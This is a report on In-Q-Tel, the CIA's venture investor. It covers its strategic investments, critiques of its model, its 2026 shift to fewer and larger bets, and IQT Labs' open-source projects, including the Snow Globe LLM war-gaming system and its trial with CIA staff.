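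Paul Kwan of General Catalyst, a venture firm that has invested alongside In-Q-Tel several times, told German that In-Q-Tel's vetting was a "stamp of approval" worth having. So In-Q-Tel probably does attract some private money, but far less than $40 per dollar.

The ratio is more useful as a measure of who pays for a product's development. The agencies benefit if private investors cover most of the cost, whether or not In-Q-Tel brought those investors in.

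### Keyhole, the Molar Mic and Quantum Systems

In-Q-Tel's supporters like to cite Keyhole, the mapping company that Google bought, as a success. It is a good example of strategic investing because In-Q-Tel invested with a particular agency in mind, and that agency soon used the product. The sale to Google is little evidence of strategic investing, since a venture fund would have been happy with it too.

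The Molar Mic, the communicator that clips onto a back tooth, is a better test because its market is so small. It picks up the wearer's voice in very loud places and sends sound back through vibrations. Rescuers used it around helicopters after Hurricane Harvey in 2017. In 2009, In-Q-Tel invested in its maker, now called Integrated Tactical Technologies. The company's chief executive, Peter Hadrovic, told German that the device would not exist without In-Q-Tel. Zheng said In-Q-Tel was content with companies that would never double an investor's money, as long as the government got a product.

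Hadrovic has reason to praise his investor, but sales figures are available for a similar company, Bounce Imaging. It makes a throwable ball covered in cameras, which police and soldiers use to see into a room before entering. Bounce had annual sales of about $1 million before In-Q-Tel invested in 2018, and expected $15 million in 2025. It already had police customers, so In-Q-Tel cannot take credit for all of that growth, but it began working with the Defense Department only after the investment.

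About 15 percent of In-Q-Tel's investments are in foreign start-ups, including 14 in Germany. Quantum Systems, a German drone maker valued at around $8 billion, is an example of strategic investment in a foreign company. Quantum's co-chief executive, Sven Kruck, said in *CIA-backed investor helped top German drones firm break into US* (O'Donnell and Rugamer, 2026) that In-Q-Tel and other American investors had helped the company win work with the CIA and the FBI. The work was modest, but it gave Quantum credibility when German demand was still weak.

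Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, who chairs the European Parliament's security and defence committee, argued that In-Q-Tel was not a purely financial investor and could gain strategic influence over European companies. The German defence ministry said shareholders should not interfere with a defence company's operations, technology or research. Jennifer Nelson, who runs In-Q-Tel's international work, called Germany an important partner and said the investments helped allied governments adopt new technology faster.

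In-Q-Tel buys shares to get technology for US intelligence agencies, so Strack-Zimmermann's description of it is accurate and close to the company's own. But there is no sign that In-Q-Tel interfered at Quantum, and Kruck said it had not sent him a "proactive email" in two years. Export rules may matter more, since Quantum needs US approval to sell other countries the technology it develops in America.

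### Reinert's case against the model

Reinert agreed that the government should work with private researchers but opposed doing so through a venture capital firm that the CIA had set up and funded. He thought the risks outweighed the benefits, the opposite of what the 2001 panel had concluded.

Reinert doubted that In-Q-Tel could compete with venture funds for talent. About a third of the companies that venture funds back fail, so the funds need very good people and pay them well. In-Q-Tel's chief executive earned $965,023 in 2010, when a managing partner at a successful Silicon Valley firm might earn $1 million to $5 million before a bonus. After Louie left in 2006, his successor lasted four months.

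Later evidence weakens this part of the argument. Christopher Darby took over later in 2006 and stayed for 17 years, and Bowsher's recent pay is within the range Reinert gave for private firms. Other government funds have had mixed results. OnPoint started with about $62 million and had almost $150 million in assets by 2009, but companies backed by Canadian government funds have lagged behind privately backed ones in going public and in innovation.

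Reinert also doubted that the CIA could make use of what In-Q-Tel found. The first QIC employees did not think the job would help their careers, and they earned much less than the In-Q-Tel staff they worked with. He was right that the problem was serious, but it is not specific to venture capital. All the corporate venture units that Mara interviewed had great difficulty getting their parent companies to use start-ups' products, because research managers distrusted anything "not invented here". Reinert wanted In-Q-Tel to stop buying shares and to pay only for licences and development, but the CIA would still have to adopt the products developed that way.

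His third concern was that owning shares could draw the CIA into disputes with private parties and foreign governments. In 2006 In-Q-Tel invested in a data company whose software Canadian hospitals used to track medical records. Ontario's government investigated whether the CIA could see the records and found no evidence that the agency was using them. In South Korea, a nominee for minister faced questions about his loyalty because he had been an In-Q-Tel director.

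Neither case did much damage, and the Korean one was not about an investment. Reinert anticipated the kind of concern that Quantum Systems later prompted in Europe. But Strack-Zimmermann's worries extended to development deals, licences and access to government contracts, which would all continue under Reinert's proposal. Ontario would probably have been just as alarmed by a CIA-funded development contract.

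Mara's survey provides the best support for Reinert's proposal. Only about a third of the companies said In-Q-Tel's purchase of shares was highly or extremely important for developing their technology, while 65 percent said the same of its development funding. More than half ranked the share purchase as the least valuable thing In-Q-Tel offered, and some said it had insisted on buying shares they did not particularly want to sell.

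However, the survey asked companies what helped them, and owning shares may mainly benefit In-Q-Tel and the agencies. Mara suggested that shares might give In-Q-Tel access to venture firms' deals and let it see what happens in the boardroom. Shares also bring in money, and without it the agencies would have to pay more or get less. Mara recommended a gradual shift towards development funding, which seems to fit his results better than ending share purchases completely.

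Reinert's call for a new independent review was better supported. The CIA renewed the charter without the full assessment that the 2001 panel had recommended, and no independent panel had done one by the time he wrote. Such a review could have tested whether the agencies end up with better technology, which the case for owning shares depends on.

### Fewer, larger bets in 2026

In May 2026, Bowsher told Axios that In-Q-Tel would make a smaller number of big investments in areas such as autonomy (machines that operate with little human control), critical infrastructure and contested logistics (supplying forces under attack). The change followed months of consultation with defence, intelligence and homeland security officials. As a result, around a dozen of its roughly 180 staff were laid off or left.

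Bowsher based his reasoning largely on the war in Ukraine, where he said a technique that works today may fail six weeks later. He thought the government should spend less on a few expensive weapons from traditional contractors and more on large numbers of cheap unmanned ones. In *Preparing America for the new era of forward deployed conflict*, In-Q-Tel argues that forces will also need software that can coordinate many different systems when communications are unreliable. It gives Kela, an Israeli company in its portfolio, as an example.

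Rubinson describes this as a move from a "technology- or investment-centric approach" to one that starts with the agencies' needs. This is an odd announcement for 2026, since In-Q-Tel was meant from the beginning to start with the CIA's problems. The new wording suggests that it had drifted from that aim as it grew from about a dozen investments a year to around 80.

Larger investments could help a company get through the expensive stage between a successful pilot and regular use, but if In-Q-Tel makes fewer investments as a result, it could back fewer companies that private investors overlook. Venture firms are already putting billions of dollars into defence technology, and they too want to find the "couple of huge winners" that Bowsher expects among the makers of unmanned systems. In-Q-Tel's money probably makes more difference to a company like the Molar Mic's maker, which few of those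 firms would consider.

The October 2026 agreement with the Department of War covers some of the same areas. According to Newsroom America, the two organisations planned to start joint pilots within weeks.

### What secrecy hides

IQT's *The In-Q-Tel Mission* says that the company announces most of its investments but that some will never be public. Less is public about adoptions, because the customer is often undisclosed even when the investment has been announced. For example, Zheng could not name the agency that wanted the Altaeros blimp, and Bounce Imaging could not say which military units use its cameras.

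Outsiders cannot calculate how many of In-Q-Tel's investments end in adoption, or how long the agencies keep using the products. Defense Tech Signals reports that more than 500 technologies have "transitioned" from over 800 investments. But an earlier In-Q-Tel count of "technology transition events", which Mara examined, included prototypes and field trials of products that agencies might never buy.

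Outsiders also cannot easily tell how typical the famous cases are. Keyhole became publicly known because it succeeded commercially, while a secret product could be a greater success or a complete waste of money. Outsiders cannot compare what an agency paid through In-Q-Tel with what it would have paid to buy the product directly, either.

Some of this secrecy is necessary, since naming a customer could reveal how an agency works. But without naming anyone, In-Q-Tel could publish yearly totals of pilots, adoptions and products still in use after three years. Those totals would show whether the larger investments of 2026 are getting more technology into use than the smaller ones did.

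## What IQT Labs did and why it published openly

IQT Labs seems to have been a department of In-Q-Tel, not a separate legal entity. In-Q-Tel's staff directory, *our team*, lists the "SVP, Deputy Director IQT Labs" alongside the company's investors and system administrators. In-Q-Tel does not appear to publish a budget for the Labs, so outsiders cannot tell how much government money went into them.

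### From Lab41 to IQT Labs

In-Q-Tel launched Lab41 in 2012 to explore how national security agencies could use machine learning. It also had an applied research lab called CosmiQ Works, which analysed satellite images and other geographic data. In Kratos' *Constellations Podcast Episode 69*, recorded around 2020, Ryan Lewis of CosmiQ Works said his group had worked on the subject for five years and had moved from preliminary research to building complete open-source models.

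In-Q-Tel still had several labs around 2020. Lab41 "ultimately" became part of IQT Labs, according to In-Q-Tel's timeline, which gives no date. CosmiQ Works, which managed SpaceNet, probably did too, since IQT Labs listed SpaceNet among its projects.

In-Q-Tel started SpaceNet in 2016 with the satellite-imagery company Radiant Solutions and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Training software to recognise something in a satellite image usually requires many images in which people have already marked it. SpaceNet gave away high-resolution images with precise labels.

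IQT Labs is easy to confuse with CIA Labs, a federal laboratory that the CIA launched in 2020. The CIA lists quantum computing, biotechnology, robotics and artificial intelligence among the laboratory's research areas. CIA Labs also manages the agency's technology transfer programs, which share inventions and research with outside organisations. In-Q-Tel is a separate company, which the CIA calls an "affiliated partner".

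### Testing a technology before there is a company

The Labs built their quick prototypes with experts from government, universities and industry, according to IQT Labs' *Technology Ahead of the Startup*.

The phrase "ahead of the startup" refers to a gap in In-Q-Tel's main business. In-Q-Tel can buy shares only in a company that exists, but a new technology may be worth testing before anyone has founded one. In-Q-Tel could learn from an early experiment what to look for when start-ups appeared, or that the idea was not ready. It is unclear how often a Labs experiment led to an investment.

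| | In-Q-Tel's investing side | IQT Labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who does the work | Start-ups, with In-Q-Tel's money and advice | In-Q-Tel's own staff, with outside collaborators |
| What comes out | Commercial products adapted for government use | Prototypes, code, data and papers |
| Who owns it | The company, with a licence for the government | In-Q-Tel and other contributors, usually with a licence for everyone |
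| Who can see it | The company and its customers, some of them secret | Anyone, once the Labs publish it |
| How In-Q-Tel judges success | Mainly by pilots and adoptions | No published measure |

Without a published measure, it is hard to say whether the Labs were good value. An experiment that stopped an agency from buying something useless would have been worth the money, but it would not have counted as an adoption.

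### Radio sensors, cameras and AI audits

IQT Labs published its code on GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop software. On its GitHub front page, it grouped its work under two themes, "Edge Technology" and "AI Assurance".

Edge technology meant devices that must work with limited resources, often far from a data centre. IQT Labs built SkyScan, which automatically photographs passing aircraft, and GamutRF, which scans and records radio signals. BirdsEye uses off-the-shelf sensors to locate moving radio transmitters, such as a drone operator's. AISonobuoy was an attempt to monitor activity at sea. The theme also included creating and labelling datasets automatically, which would reduce the need to label images by hand.

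In their AI assurance work, the Labs studied what can go wrong with an AI system, from the sensor that collects its data to the person who reads its output. The work they listed included an audit of a language model ("NLP Model Audit") and an exercise in which people respond to an AI accident. They also wrote daisybell, a program that checks AI models for problems before deployment. IQT Labs also published FakeFinder, which compares programs for detecting deepfakes.

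In-Q-Tel was a sensible place for this kind of testing. An agency that buys a commercial AI model needs to know how the model fails, and the seller has little reason to publicize that. In-Q-Tel also has a conflict of interest when it owns shares in the seller, but that would not apply to an open-source model.

### How Snow Globe works

Snow Globe uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to play war games. A war game is an exercise in which people make decisions in a realistic crisis, which could be a natural disaster or a technical failure instead of a war. In-Q-Tel staff members Daniel Hogan and Andrea Brennen described the system in an April 2024 paper and released the code with it.

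*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) argued that qualitative war games had been impossible to automate until LLMs could read a description of a crisis and write a sensible response. In these games, players say in their own words what they would do, and a moderator decides what happens next. Computers have played quantitative war games for decades, because players choose from a fixed list of moves and the rules determine the result.

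A typical move in Snow Globe has four steps:

1. The moderator program, called the "control", gives each player the history of the game so far.
2. The LLM plays each character according to a "persona", a short description of that character's outlook, and answers the question "What action or actions do you take in response?"
3. The control has the LLM combine the players' plans into a story of what happens over the next month, or some other period.
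4. The control adds the story to the history, and the next move begins.

Real crises also include events that no leader ordered, such as riots. Hogan and Brennen found that they could get the LLM to invent these by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to its instructions. They argued that hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to make things up, is useful in a war game because the moderator has to invent plausible events. But the LLM sometimes invented plans that the players had never made.

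People can take over any of the roles through a web page. A human player can face an AI opponent or have a staff of AI advisers with different personas. Users can also write their own scenarios. The example on the project's GitHub page, IQT Labs' *Snow Globe*, is a real crisis from 1981, when a Soviet submarine ran aground near a Swedish naval base. The scenario renames the countries Taigastan and Glacia.

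Hogan and Brennen tested Snow Globe on two games. The first was HAIWIRE, an exercise about AI accidents that the Labs had published in 2023. In one example, a company's chess-playing robot breaks the finger of its seven-year-old opponent, and the LLM has to respond as the company's management. A small group of people might need 20 minutes or more for a full game, while Snow Globe finished in less than a minute.

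The second was a dispute between two invented nuclear powers, Azuristan and Crimsonia, over a province that has declared independence. Hogan and Brennen gave each leader either a "dove" persona, which put avoiding war first, or a "hawk" persona, which put other national interests first. They ran three combinations 20 times each:

| Azuristan's leader | Crimsonia's leader | Games with armed conflict |
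| --- | --- | --- |
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 |

An earlier study, in which an LLM chose from prewritten options, found that LLMs were poor at taking players' backgrounds into account. Hogan and Brennen's results suggest that personas do matter in an open-ended game. Chance could easily explain the difference between one war and four, but almost certainly not the difference between four and 14.

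However, the hawks' personas included instructions to pursue their goals even if that required starting a war. The experiment therefore mostly shows that the LLM followed its instructions, and provides little evidence about how real leaders behave. Hogan and Brennen warned against relying heavily on the exact probabilities. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a 2026 commentary on LLMs in nuclear war games, argues more generally that such games provide data about the LLMs.

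### The game with CIA staff

In-Q-Tel and the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation used Snow Globe for a different purpose: to learn how intelligence officers might work with AI assistants. They held their first joint game at In-Q-Tel in April 2025, with six human players. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, reported the results in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence* that December. (The journal spells Andrea Brennen's name "Brennan".)

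The team's earlier practice game went less well. It used Mistral 7B, a small open-source LLM that can run on an ordinary laptop. Several players treated their assistants like a search engine and asked about current events, although the model had no information from after 2022. Some became frustrated. The team also tried to personalise each player's assistant, based on a survey of what players wanted, but the assistants all behaved much alike.

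For the April game, the team switched to OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o and wrote a user guide with sample prompts. Players now chose from six ready-made personas, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor and a Strategist, and worked together on a response to a geopolitical crisis. They used the assistants for tasks such as looking up facts, comparing courses of action and drafting recommendations.

The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters of survey respondents said the assistant had helped them or their team achieve their goals, and three-quarters said it had suggested something they had not considered. Only four people seem to have answered, because neither five nor six whole-number scores can average 4.25, so "three-quarters" would mean three people.

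Brennan and colleagues did not report a comparison with players who had no AI assistant, so it is unclear whether the assistants led to better decisions. All the respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but this was their impression, not a measure of its accuracy. Only one player, who had much more experience writing prompts than the others, asked the assistant to show its sources and reasoning.

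That detail gives some support to flyingpenguin's *Snow Globe*, a hostile blog post which argues that the system overwhelms people with plausible-sounding material until they stop questioning the premise. But the players did not accept everything they were given, and long answers often put them off.

Hogan and Brennen had considered it crucial to be able to run an LLM locally when information could not leave the building, but the small local model disappointed the players. Its answers often leaned towards diplomacy even when its persona called for something else. GPT-4o did better but ran on another company's service. This was acceptable for an unclassified game with fictional country names, but real intelligence work would need a capable model on the agency's own computers. Both models are now old, and better local ones would probably reduce the problem.

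### The arguments for and against open publication

The Labs released Snow Globe and most of their other code under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright and licence notices. Although In-Q-Tel serves secret agencies, publishing openly follows fairly naturally from its founders' decision to keep its work unclassified.

Openness made it easier to work with outsiders, most of whom have no security clearance. SpaceNet depended on two companies, and its images were meant for researchers anywhere. Snow Globe relied largely on other people's open-source work, including Mistral's model and a public dataset that volunteers had used to turn that model into a chatbot. In a secret project, the Labs could have used all of this but could not have shown the results to the people who made it possible.

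Publishing openly also let outsiders check the work. The weakness in the Azuristan experiment is easy to find because Hogan and Brennen published the exact wording of the personas. A company selling a similar product to the CIA might have shown it only the number of wars.

Publishing openly also makes software easier to reuse. An agency can download free software without holding a competition or signing a contract, which avoids some of the purchasing problems that led to In-Q-Tel's creation. It would still have to check that the software was secure. By April 2026, GitHub users had made 50 linked copies of SkyScan and 21 of Snow Globe. Both numbers are modest, and people often copy code without using it.

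One objection to publishing openly is that rivals can use the code too. This hardly matters for Snow Globe, because the paper's main ideas are simple and any government with access to an LLM could build something similar. BirdsEye is more worrying, since any army would like to find drone operators. It uses ordinary commercial sensors, so a capable state could probably develop such a system itself, but an armed group with few engineers might gain more from having it ready-made.

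Publishing code also reveals little about what the agencies do with it. The Apache licence does not require users to share their changes, so the CIA could connect Snow Globe to classified files without telling anyone. The Labs decided what to release, and outsiders cannot know what they held back. The article on the April 2025 game is unusual in describing how CIA staff used a Labs project, but that game was an unclassified experiment.

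The Labs can fairly describe their software as "open source", but that does not mean the agencies' use of it is open. For most projects, the benefits of publishing still seem to outweigh the risks. The Labs gave up little by releasing a war game or a set of labelled images, and the agencies kept the right to use them in secret.

### Archived projects and the Labs' status in 2026

Brennan and colleagues ended their article with plans for another game that would use declassified data and more complex crises. On 18 March 2026, about three months after the article appeared, IQT Labs archived the Snow Globe repository. People can still read and copy an archived repository, but nobody can change it unless the owner reopens it.

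Snow Globe was one of many repositories that IQT Labs archived. The lab had archived GamutRF and FakeFinder by January 2026, when Snow Globe was still open, and by May it had archived at least 21 of its 30 most recently updated repositories. SkyScan remained open but had not been updated since July 2024. In April, the lab's GitHub front page still listed GamutRF as an active project.

In-Q-Tel does not appear to have explained the archiving. The timing might suggest a link with its move to fewer, larger investments, which it began to signal in January and Axios reported in May. But Axios did not mention the Labs or say which teams had lost staff, and GamutRF may have been archived before any of this.

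In-Q-Tel has also said less about the Labs in public. In its autumn 2025 round-up, IQT promoted the CIA article and called Snow Globe "experimental". Its spring 2026 round-up covered investments, podcasts and public appearances, but no Labs projects (IQT, 2026). By July, In-Q-Tel's main page about itself did not mention the Labs either. Its online timeline still says that the Labs continue their "hands-on exploration of emerging technologies", but the last entry is for 2024.

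The Labs may have closed, shrunk or switched to unpublished work. They may also have changed their name, since the CIA article credits Snow Globe to "IQT's Applied Research Team" but gives Brennen and Hogan job titles at IQT Labs.

According to FedScoop, the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation also changed in mid-2026, becoming the Directorate of Mission Systems, with a narrower focus on functions such as cybersecurity and data infrastructure. It is unclear whether the new directorate will continue the war games.

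The Snow Globe software was still available in May 2026. People could install it from PyPI, the standard website for sharing Python software, and GitHub had a copy under the account "dphogan", presumably Hogan's own. This is an advantage of open publication, because a closed prototype could have disappeared when In-Q-Tel stopped working on it. But Snow Globe relies on other software that keeps changing, so someone will have to maintain it to keep it working.
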